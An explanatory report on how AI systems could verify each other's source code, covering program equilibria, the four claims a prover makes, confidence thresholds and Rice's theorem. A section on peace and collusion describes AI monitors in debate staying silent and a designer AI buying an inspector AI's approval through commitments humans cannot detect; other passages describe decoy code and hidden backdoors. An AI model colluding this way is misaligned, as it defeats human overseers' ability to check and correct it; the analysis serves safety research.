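# How one AI could prove its source code to another

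## Why two AIs would want to see each other's code

Source-code verification between AI systems is the problem of how one AI can show what program decides its actions to another AI that has no reason to trust it. The problem grew out of game theory. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have known that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in games where players without that ability cannot. They assume in their models that each program receives a true copy of the other. In practice, someone has to supply that copy and give reason to believe it is genuine, and the party best placed to do so may also gain from forging it.

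Suppose two AIs with no shared history meet only once, and no court can punish either of them for breaking a promise. Each controls something the other wants, and both would do better if both kept a bargain than if neither did. In this report, an AI's "counterpart" is the other AI in such an encounter, whose interests may differ and which may gain by deceiving.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

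Game theorists model this encounter as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
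|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the counterpart defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. In both cases, defecting earns a player 1 more and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. The counterpart faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Talking beforehand does not help, because promises don't change the payoffs.

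People often cooperate in situations that look like this one, usually because the table leaves something out, such as the other customers a merchant loses by cheating one. Critch stipulates that the payoffs already include any such harm to reputation, and two AIs with no common acquaintances would suffer none.

Repetition is the economists' standard remedy, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) ranks it as perhaps the most effective. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, each values a unit in the next round at a fraction γ of a unit now, and both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation does at least as well whenever γ is one half or more, so players who care enough about the future can hold each other to it. For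 the two AIs above, γ is zero, so repetition gives them no reason to cooperate. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) find this remedy inadequate for advanced AI more generally. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Even for repeated games, they report a model of players on a social network in which a gradual change in the parameters causes a sudden shift from full cooperation to none.

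Law changes the payoffs directly. A fine of 2 units on every defection would leave a defector with 1 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and with −1 instead of 1 against another defector, so cooperation would dominate. But somebody has to notice the breach and be strong enough to collect the fine from an unwilling AI.

Another argument for cooperation is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so each should choose as if choosing for both. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Decision theorists still dispute whether it is sound. Even if it is, two AIs that are strangers would first need evidence that they reason alike, and for that they would need to see each other's code.

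### What reading the code changes

Source code is the text a software developer writes to create a program. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe it as a written specification of how the program will behave. A computer can run this text as instructions or read it as a file and compare it with other files. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, credits this dual role to John von Neumann and bases his result on it. One program can take another program's text as input and base its decision on what the text contains.

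This undermines the argument for defection, which compared a player's payoffs while holding the counterpart's action fixed. If the counterpart's action depends on the text of the player's program, a player that rewrites its program to defect may cause the counterpart to switch from cooperation to defection. The payoffs in the table are unchanged, but a player can no longer count on raising its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

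The formal version adds a second game, in which two designers each submit a program to play the first. Each program receives the other's text and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the designers collect the payoffs from the table. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of how this could matter in practice. Two charitable funds, each managed by an open-source AI, each have $10,000 left to allocate. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar and, we assume, clean streets in the other town at nothing. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units; if both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. If one spends locally while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.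 Dividing these totals by 10,000 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 0. Each fund would be willing to give to the climate on the condition that the other does too, and it could implement that condition with a program that reads the other fund's program.

### The text-equality program

The simplest program that achieves cooperation cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues find it in work by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee from the 1980s. Tennenholtz arrived at it again in 2004, this time as an equilibrium between the people who submit the programs.

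If both designers submit this program, each copy finds that the two texts are identical and cooperates, so each designer gets 2. If one designer submits a different program, the other designer's program detects the difference and defects. The designer who deviated then gets 1 if their program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither designer can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The threat works because nobody can change what a program does without changing its text. As long as the displayed text is the text that runs, a designer can't keep the counterpart's cooperation and defect anyway. For the same reason, the text-equality program never gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0, since it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates.

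The weakness of this test is that it requires the two programs' texts to be identical. Critch points out that adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, makes the test fail. Two versions of the program in different programming languages also defect against each other, even though their designers meant the same thing. The two charitable funds would have this problem immediately, since each AI presumably contains code about its own town. A designer could supply a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to write it beforehand, and Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to end in something like all-out war between incompatible cliques. The requirement is close to absurd for two AIs that have never met, because they would have to arrive at the same text, character for character, before communicating.

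Later authors therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or that simulate the other program and copy its move. These designs tolerate differences in how the code is written, but they still need the other program's true source code.

### Tennenholtz's theorem

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a special case of a more general result. Tennenholtz asks which payoffs program equilibria can support in any finite game, and the answer turns on a quantity he calls the threat point. A player's threat point is the most that the player can secure when everybody else does their worst to hold it down:

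v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's own strategies of u_i),

where u_i is player i's payoff and the strategies of the others may involve chance. In the table above, the worst the counterpart can do is defect, and the best reply to that earns 1, so both threat points are 1. The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that some combination of (possibly randomised) strategies produces and that give every player at least its threat point.

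The proof extends the text-equality program. The designers all submit the same text, which contains a strategy for each player and a punishment that holds that player to its threat point. When the texts match, each program plays its strategy. When one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment meant for that player. Deviating therefore yields at most the threat point, and the agreed strategies already give every player at least that much.

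Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, so that every program reaches a decision. Fortnow's later *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows any program but reduces the payoffs slightly with each step of computation, so a designer whose program runs forever gets nothing. Fortnow reached a similarly wide range of outcomes.

The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Its condition is met when both players get 2, but also when both get 1, as happens when two programs ignore their input and always defect. Those programs are in equilibrium because neither designer can do better against a program that always defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an equilibrium survives at every level of transparency, from programs that see nothing of each other to programs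 that see everything.

Lopsided outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time. The first gets 1 on average and the second gets 2.5. A text that prescribes this arrangement and punishes any departure from it is an equilibrium, because the disadvantaged player cannot get more than 1 by refusing. The theorem rules out only the two cells in the table where one player cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

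### Bargaining and enforcement

Any conflict of this kind can be divided into two problems. Bargaining is choosing an outcome, and enforcement is making sure that nobody cheats afterward. Proofs about code are relevant only to enforcement.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which agents have different preferences over Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where no one can gain unless someone else loses. Mutual cooperation, which gives each side 2, is Pareto-efficient, and so is the split of 1 and 2.5. Suppose one AI uses a program of Tennenholtz's type that prescribes the even split, and the other uses one that prescribes the uneven split in its own favour. Because the texts differ, both programs carry out the punishment and each side gets 1, even though each AI read the other's code perfectly and better inspection would not have helped.

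How much an AI gains from solving enforcement depends on whether enforcement or bargaining is the harder problem. One view is that bargaining is harder, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to choose fairly among efficient outcomes, or even to distinguish bargaining clearly from extortion, whereas machines that can inspect each other's code should find enforcement fairly easy. Human organisations suggest that enforcement is harder. Large companies spend heavily on watching for shirkers, and their employees might all agree to stop political infighting if the agreement could be enforced. Academics are rewarded more readily for publishing papers than for working on important problems, at least partly because publication is easy to verify. If most of the waste in human affairs comes from the difficulty of enforcement, agents that could verify one another's intentions would have a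 large advantage over us even if they were no better at bargaining.

### Peace among AIs, and collusion

Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* considers what such an advantage would mean for humans. Dai had proposed in 2008 and 2009 that two AIs could enforce a deal by building a new machine together. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property. Dai replies that AIs able to bind themselves to one another would not need law for that purpose, and humans would lose its protection. The AIs would save considerable resources, because they could trade without courts and disarm without fear of a surprise attack.

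The same ability threatens safety methods that use one AI to check another. In debate, for example, two AIs look for flaws in each other's reasoning so that a human doesn't have to find them alone. Duclaux and colleagues observe that when each AI is individually tempted to report the other, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping quiet. The overseers are therefore relying on both AIs to defect by reporting each other.

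Giving two AIs different goals may not stop them from colluding. Suppose one AI designs a machine and another, with different goals, inspects the design for hidden dangers. The designer commits to sharing whatever it gains with any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has something to gain by approving. The human overseers cannot understand either AI's code, so they can't detect the deal or offer a better one that the AIs could verify. Gietelink Oldenziel's note *Proof of Collusion* sketches how future AIs might make such a deal using cryptographic proofs about their own neural networks while appearing to debate honestly.

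He presents the note as a set of loose ideas whose arguments are not yet rigorous. A reply to it makes the fair objection that formal proofs about neural networks look extremely hard to obtain, and that if people could produce them at scale, they could use them to check AIs for safety in the first place. This objection is weaker if AIs get the tools before humans do, or if checking the proofs takes abilities that only AIs have.

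### The missing referee

Peaceful trade and collusion both depend on a guarantee that the source code a player reads is the code that decides the other player's move. The theory builds this guarantee into the game. In Tennenholtz's setting, the designers hand their programs to a shared computer, which compares the texts and runs them. In the formalism of Critch and colleagues, every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code, and the rule that computes the outcome passes this copy to the opponent. Critch calls access to another agent's source code "trivial for computer systems". That is true of copying a file, but the file may not be the code that the other agent actually runs.

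Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and work out what happens without it. In their model, a program receives only some evidence about its opponent, which may fit several different programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit and any evidence that program might receive, the player could substitute another program that looks the same to the counterpart and takes any action the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If the counterpart would cooperate based on what it sees, a player could swap in a lookalike that defects and collect 3 instead of 2, and the counterpart can foresee this.

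Each AI needs evidence that would have come out differently if the other were going to defect. Sending code, even a great deal of it, does not necessarily provide this. In an exchange that accompanies *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon shows how easily it can fail. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its counterpart does, presents it as its own source code, and asks for cooperation. The counterpart verifies that the program behaves as claimed and cooperates. The AI defects, because it was never running that program.

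## What exactly has to be proved

The AI that falls for Stiennon's trick checks the program's text correctly, but the text can't support the conclusion the AI then draws about a machine.

The prover is the party that makes a claim about its own code, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. When two AIs each want to see the other's code, each plays both roles. A prover that says "this is my source code" to gain the verifier's cooperation is making four claims, any of which can be false while the other three are true: that the program behaves as described, that it is the program now running, that it will still be running when the time comes to act, and that nothing else the prover controls will undo what the program does.

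### Four claims in one sentence

The property claim is that a given program text behaves in a stated way, for example that it cooperates with anyone who cooperates. This claim concerns only the text, so a verifier can try to settle it by reasoning, without going near the prover's hardware. (Reasoning has limits here too, since many questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right yes or no in every case.)

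A claim about a program's properties can be false by accident. In 2016 investors put money into The DAO, a venture fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone could read the exact code that ran, but attackers found a flaw that the investors had missed and drained about $50 million. A prover could also plant a flaw on purpose. *Proof of Collusion* raises the possibility that a program could look cooperative but contain a backdoor that makes it stop cooperating under some hidden condition, and that no feasible amount of computation would reveal the backdoor.

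The identity claim is that the text shown is the program the prover is running. In Stiennon's example, only this claim is false, because the prover shows a decoy and runs a different program. The decoy does cooperate with anyone who cooperates, and the program the prover runs never changes and has no second agent interfering with it.

Stiennon distinguishes A1, the AI doing the talking, from A2, a program with attractive properties. Cryptography and formal proof may let A1 show that it possesses A2. But cooperation also requires a proof that A1 is A2, which theorems about A2 alone cannot provide. Stiennon thinks secure hardware, together with audits of chip designs and chip factories, could provide that proof.

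The persistence claim is that the program will still be unaltered and in control of the prover when it is time to act. Suppose the verifier inspects the prover's machine at noon and finds exactly the program the prover described. At one o'clock the prover's owner installs a patch that changes a single line, and at two the prover defects. The inspection was accurate, and the prover may not have been lying at noon, since the owner may have thought of the patch only afterward.

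A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit involves a similar delay. In the version in the essay *Precommitments*, a driver famous for reading faces finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers him a lift for $1,000, payable in town. If the traveller always does whatever benefits him most at the time, he would have no reason to pay after arriving, so the driver, who can see this, leaves him there. A traveller who keeps his promises gets the lift. If the traveller were an AI, the driver would also have to worry that it might promise sincerely, then rewrite its own character on the way into town and refuse to pay.

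The same essay recalls Odysseus's remedy. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast until the ship had passed their island. The ropes worked because he could not untie them himself. A prover in his position would have to give up the power to change its own program, at least until the bargain is complete, so it could not repair any faults it discovered in the meantime.

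The exclusivity claim is that nothing else under the prover's control will undo what the program does. Suppose the two charitable funds from the previous section verify each other's programs, and both programs send their $10,000 to climate work. One fund's owner also runs a second agent with access to the same bank account, which then cancels the transfer and spends the money on the town's streets. The verified program ran as written, but the other fund still ends up with the lone cooperator's payoff.

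This problem arises whenever an AI commits itself through a delegate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents "bound to auditable instructions". Such a subagent could fully satisfy the property, identity and persistence claims. But its maker also controls other things, and an audit of the subagent's instructions gives no information about them. Exclusivity is also a negative claim, so evidence that one program is running is not evidence that no other program is running, on the same machine or another.

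### How sure the verifier must be

If neither AI could ever detect a false claim, both would defect, like Duclaux and colleagues' players with undetectable deviations. In most real cases, the verifier has some evidence but not enough for certainty. *Precommitments* borrows a word for this from the philosopher David Gauthier, who called people "translucent", meaning that others can tell whether they are disposed to cooperate, "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". The verifier then needs to know how much certainty is enough.

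Suppose the prover shows a program that cooperates if and only if the verifier does. Let p be the probability that all four claims hold, so that this program determines the prover's move. Assume that otherwise the prover defects. Let R be the verifier's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S when only the verifier cooperates.

If the verifier defects, the prover defects in either case, and the verifier gets P. If the verifier cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. Cooperating therefore pays when

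pR + (1 − p)S > P,

which rearranges to

p > (P − S)/(R − S).

The payoff of 3 for a successful betrayal does not appear in this formula because the verifier cannot get it. The program shown would not cooperate with a defector, and by assumption any other program defects.

With the payoffs used so far, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so the threshold is 1/2. The verifier should cooperate as long as the program shown is more likely than not to be in charge. Relaxing the assumption about the other program doesn't change the threshold, because defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating against any program that ignores the verifier's move.

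Now suppose the two AIs are agreeing to disarm, and an AI that disarms alone gets −98. The threshold becomes (1 + 98)/(2 + 98), or 99/100. The table shows how the threshold changes with the payoff for disarming alone when R and P stay at 2 and 1.

| Payoff to the betrayed party (S) | Loss from betrayal (P − S) | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −8 | 9 | 9/10 |
| −98 | 99 | 99/100 |
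| −998 | 999 | 999/1000 |

The odds that the program shown controls the other AI's behavior must be better than the ratio of what the verifier stands to lose, P − S, to what it stands to gain, R − P. No finite loss raises the required probability to 1, so mathematical proof is often unnecessary, and an AI that always insisted on it would turn down many good bargains. But the required probability rises with the potential loss from betrayal, and for something like disarmament it is very high.

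In the formula, trusting a hostile AI counts as a loss only to the extent that it is worse than refusing to cooperate. Suppose refusal means an arms race worth −50 to the verifier, while R is still 2 and S is still −98. The threshold is then 48/100, lower than in the original game. This partly answers the objection that no probability short of 1 could justify cooperating when a mistake could mean destruction. An AI that can safely refuse should demand far more assurance than one that is in mortal danger whatever it does.

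Since p is the probability that all four claims hold, it cannot exceed the probability of the least certain one. If a verifier is only 60% confident in the identity claim, p is at most 0.6, even with a flawless proof of the property claim. Small doubts also add up. If each claim is 95% likely and the four are independent, p is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. That is well above a threshold of 1/2 but far below 99/100, which would require about 99.75% confidence in each claim.

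A verifier that cannot raise p far enough may be able to reduce its loss instead. If the prover deposits 90 units with a third party, who will pay them to the verifier after a betrayal, S rises from −98 to −8 and the threshold falls to 9/10. Someone then has to establish whether a betrayal took place. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that suit this arrangement, because the other players or an outside observer can verify them by observing the game. For two strangers with no third party, such a check comes too late, because the verifier sees the betrayal only after it has suffered the loss.

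### Kernel and context

Any check leaves the verifier trusting something, and that trust can be divided into the kernel and the context. The kernel is the mechanism that does the checking. The context is the verifier's other beliefs about the world that let it interpret the result as information about the bargain. In a doping test, the kernel is the laboratory's chemistry, and the context includes the beliefs that the sample came from the right athlete and that the laboratory tests for the drugs athletes actually take.

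A check lets a verifier trust a mechanism it can take apart and test, along with some beliefs about the circumstances, instead of a stranger's intentions. This usually requires much less trust, but the mechanism can fail or the beliefs can be wrong.

Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, including proofs about other programs, had a faulty kernel. Tristan Stérin used an AI model to search it for bugs and found seven ways to make it accept a proof of a false theorem. The underlying logic was sound, but the code that implemented it had faults, which Rocq's developers repaired. A cautious verifier can protect itself further by running a proof through several checkers that different people wrote in different languages.

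The collapse of the digital currency UST in 2022 was a failure of context. Its designers meant each UST to stay worth one dollar, and their program let holders exchange it for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA. The program had no bug, but the exchange was only worth having while people wanted LUNA. When they lost confidence in it, about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. No program could have guaranteed the public's continued confidence, even if the specification had required it.

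Context also includes whoever can overrule the mechanism. After the attack on The DAO, Ethereum's community adopted a revised version of the blockchain that returned the investors' money, although the program had run exactly as written.

Exclusivity depends on context more than the other three claims do. A verifier can examine a proof checker or a chip, but it has to judge from general knowledge how many other machines the prover might own. The verifier can turn some of this context into kernel, for instance by metering the electricity at every site the prover is known to use, but it would still rely on its list of sites being complete.

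### The running code is an empirical fact

Which code a machine is running is a fact about the physical world, so a verifier has to learn it by observing and drawing inferences. Better proof checkers therefore won't settle the identity claim.

A verifier cannot deduce which program a prover is running from its messages alone. Suppose an honest prover runs a program H. A liar with a copy of H can use it to answer the verifier's questions, then make the final decision without it. The verifier receives the same answers in both cases, so it cannot use them to tell the two provers apart. Running its own copy of H and comparing the copy's predictions with the prover's behaviour does not help either, because the liar will match those predictions until the final decision.

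The verifier therefore needs evidence about the machine itself, in addition to the messages it sends. It might attach instruments to the prover's processor, copy the contents of the memory, work out from the copy what code is running, and then prove what that code does. The last step is a deduction that relies on the instrument readings, so its conclusion may be wrong if they are false. The readings may be false if the prover supplied the instruments or had time to tamper with them.

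Scale is another obstacle. A verifier could attach a probe to one simple processor, but today's large AIs run on many chips at once, and nobody could realistically inspect them all this way. A prover might offer to condense itself enough to run on a single processor while the verifier watches. The verifier would then have to find out whether the original was still running elsewhere, so the exclusivity claim would still need to be proved.

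These obstacles don't make the problem hopeless, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose the verifier begins by thinking that the prover is as likely to be lying as honest. Honest provers always pass its check, and liars pass with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prover who passes is honest is

p = 1/(1 + f).

If the check is just reading a file the prover sends, every liar passes and p stays at 1/2. If one liar in ten passes, p is about 0.91. If one in a hundred passes, p is just over 0.99, which is barely enough for the disarmament bargain.

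A good check also discourages lying. With the original payoffs, an honest prover gets 2. A liar gets 3 if it passes, which happens with probability f, and 1 if the verifier catches it and defects, for an average of 1 + 2f. Lying does better only if f is greater than 1/2, so a check only has to catch most liars to make honesty the better policy.

Airport guards know roughly what they are looking for, but an AI may not. If it faces a stranger of equal or greater ability, it may never have thought of the method the stranger will use to cheat, and then its estimate of f is little more than a guess. It can be more confident in the estimate if cheating would require defeating a physical obstacle that it understands. This makes it attractive to use attestation, in which a hardware component signs a statement about the software it has loaded, or to build a new machine that both parties watch from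 the start.

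## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

A verifier that has a true copy of the prover's program still has to work out what the program will do. The best-known obstacle is Rice's theorem, from *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate. This doesn't defeat the property claim, because two AIs that want to reach a bargain don't need such an algorithm.

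### Semantic and syntactic properties

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, so two programs that run forever on the same inputs and give the same output on all others either both have the property or both lack it. For example, outputting "cooperate" when given the verifier's text is a semantic property. Syntactic properties are properties of the text itself, such as being under 1,000 characters long or matching another text exactly. A checker can settle these by reading the text from start to finish, which is all the text-equality program does.

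A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Cooperating on a given input is non-trivial, because a program that always outputs "cooperate" has the property and one that always outputs "defect" lacks it.

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the modern form in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Let φ_x be the function that program number x computes, which may be undefined on some inputs because the program may never return an answer. Let P be a set that contains some but not all of these functions. Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every x, whether φ_x belongs to P.

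Rice's theorem concerns algorithms that must answer correctly for every program. An algorithm that answered correctly for a trillion programs but never finished on one more would not count as a decider. Rice remarked that there would be "special methods for particular functions".

### The halting problem

The proof of Rice's theorem depends on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. The problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever.

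Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's text and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

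Running the program does not solve the problem. An observer will eventually see the program halt if it does, but if it is still running after a year, the observer can't tell whether it will halt later or run forever.

### Why no algorithm can decide cooperation

Fix one input, say the text of the verifier's program, and suppose there were an algorithm that could decide, for any program, whether it outputs "cooperate" on that input. Take any program M and any input w for M. From these, construct a new program T:

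```
T(input):
    run M on w
    output "cooperate"
```

T ignores its own input. If M halts on w, T reaches its second line and cooperates. If M runs forever on w, T never reaches that line and outputs nothing. T therefore cooperates on the chosen input if and only if M halts on w.

We can write T mechanically without running it, so it doesn't matter if M runs forever. If we gave the text of T to the supposed algorithm, we could determine from its answer whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

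The general case needs only a small change. Take any non-trivial semantic property, and assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If such a program has the property, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program C has it. Let T run M on w, discard the result, and then run C on T's own input. If M halts on w, T computes the same function as C, so it has the property. If M does not halt on w, T runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore again decide whether M halts on w.

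A more intelligent verifier faces the same limit. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, and that physical processes, as far as current physics shows, can compute only what an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could. A very capable AI might find answers far faster than people, but it could not solve the halting problem.

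### Programs that always halt

In the proof, T either cooperates or runs forever, so a verifier might try to avoid the theorem by dealing only with programs that always halt. A designer can guarantee halting by adding a counter that stops the program after a fixed number of steps and outputs "defect".

This does help with a single input. The verifier runs the program on that input, waits for it to stop and reads the output. (Two programs that each begin by running the other would both use up their counters and defect, so they would need some cleverer way of predicting each other.)

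One input may not be enough, however. The verifier may not know in advance what the program will receive, since the input could include later messages or the state of the world at the time. It may also want to know whether the program cooperates with every opponent. That question remains undecidable even if every program halts. Take any M and w as before, and construct this program:

```
Q(opponent's text):
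    let n be the number of characters in the opponent's text
    run M on w for at most n steps
    if M has halted, output "defect"
    otherwise, output "cooperate"
```

Q always halts, because it runs M for at most n steps. If M never halts on w, Q cooperates with every opponent. If M halts after k steps, Q defects against every opponent whose text has k characters or more. An algorithm that could decide whether Q cooperates with every opponent would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

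The weaker promise to cooperate with anyone who cooperates is no easier to check. A designer can make an always-cooperating program arbitrarily long by adding comments, so if M halts, Q defects against some unconditional cooperators.

Such a program's defections could be very hard to find by testing. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a machine with five internal states, discovered by Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock in 1989, that starts from a blank memory and halts after 47,176,870 steps. If this machine is M, Q cooperates with every opponent shorter than 47,176,870 characters and defects against all the others. A verifier could test Q against a million programs of ordinary length and see only cooperation. With the record six-state machine, which runs for more than 10^36534 steps, Q would defect only against opponents too long to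 exist in the physical universe. A decider would still have to report that Q does not cooperate with every opponent.

Rice proved that even for functions that always give an output, no general method can determine any non-trivial property of the set of outputs a function produces. "Cooperates with every opponent" is such a property, because it means the function's only output is "cooperate".

### Questions a verifier can still settle

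The verifier could set a deadline and ask whether a program outputs "cooperate" on a given input within a million steps. This isn't a semantic property, because two programs may compute the same function when only the faster one meets the deadline. The verifier can find out by running the program for that many steps. In a real bargain, a program that hasn't answered by the deadline may be as bad as one that defects, so this is often all the verifier needs to know.

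The table compares these questions for arbitrary programs and for programs that always halt.

| Question about a program | Arbitrary programs | Programs that always halt |
|---|---|---|
| Is its text identical to this one? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does it cooperate on this input within a million steps? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does it cooperate on this input? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Does it cooperate on every input? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

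"Undecidable" here means that no procedure can answer the question for every program in the class. People can still prove that particular programs cooperate on every input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what that program will do. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

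Some well-behaved programs will have no proof, though. Take any formal system that proves only truths about programs and whose proofs a computer can check. Suppose it contained a proof for every version of Q that cooperates with all opponents. We could then search through all possible proofs and all possible opponents in parallel until we found either a proof that Q always cooperates or an opponent that Q betrays. Either result would tell us whether M halts. No method can determine this for every M, so some versions of Q cooperate with everyone although the system contains no proof of it. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes from it that any sound verifier will fail to certify some safe systems.

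A verifier can tolerate that kind of failure. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of program that would defeat any checker claimed to be perfect. The program runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Now suppose the checker is cautious, meaning that it always answers "accept" or "refuse" and never accepts a program that fails to cooperate. The program defects if this checker accepts it and cooperates if the checker refuses it. Since the checker never accepts a defector, it must refuse the program, and so it turns away a cooperator without exposing the verifier to betrayal.

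In the disarmament example, the verifier loses 1 unit if it refuses an honest prover and 99 if it accepts a treacherous one. Suppose half of all provers are honest. With a checker that refuses half of the honest provers and accepts no treacherous ones, the verifier loses an average of 0.25 units per encounter. With a checker that accepts every honest prover but also 1% of the treacherous ones, it loses almost 0.5.

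The difference grows if a prover can study the checker beforehand. If the cautious checker refuses an honest prover's program, the prover can rewrite it and try again. A treacherous prover can also try many programs, but the cautious checker will never accept a bad one. If a checker does accept bad programs, even very rarely, a determined prover can search for one and submit it, so the checker's error rate on ordinary programs is a poor measure of the risk.

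### Strangers who want to be read

Rice's theorem applies when the verifier must handle any program it is given. But a prover can choose its program, and if it wants the verifier's cooperation, it has good reason to choose one that the verifier can understand. It could also work out a proof and send it with the program, so that the verifier only has to check the proof.

The prover may give up very little by doing this. Suppose it runs a version of Q that cooperates with everyone, though this can't be proved. It could replace Q with a single line that outputs "cooperate". The two programs behave identically, and the proof for the new one is trivial. The prover only has to be willing to let the new program make its decision, and doesn't have to prove that the two are equivalent.

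CSER points out that programmers can write their code so that it is easier to verify, and that specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof of program correctness, do so routinely and have even proved an operating system correct. In CSER's view, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

The verifier can also learn something when a prover shows an unreadable program without a proof that it cooperates. Suppose the verifier initially gives the program a 50% chance of cooperating, and provers with cooperative programs supply a proof nine times out of ten. Other provers never can, because a sound system contains no proof of a false claim. If no proof arrives, the probability that the program cooperates falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%. The verifier can draw this conclusion without analysing the program, but it must know that supplying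 a proof would have been easy for a prover with a cooperative program.

A prover that already exists as an enormous neural network may have no readable version of itself to offer, and a verifier should not treat its failure to provide one as evidence of guilt. Rice's theorem also remains an obstacle to spying, because an AI that has secretly copied a rival's program cannot count on the rival having written it to be understood.

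### Finite computers

The proofs above assume computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A verifier could therefore decide whether the machine halts by counting its steps. If the machine's inputs also have a maximum length, the verifier could try them all. On this view, everything about real machines is decidable and Rice's theorem is irrelevant to them.

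The objection is correct about decidability, but checking every input would take too long. Suppose a program accepts inputs of only 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text and far shorter than another AI's source code. That allows 2^100 possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A verifier that tried a billion per second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

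Melo and colleagues accept that finite machines are decidable in theory and suggest keeping the number of possibilities nearer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 possibilities would take one verifier about 38 million years to check at a billion per second, and a million such verifiers would still need about 38 years.

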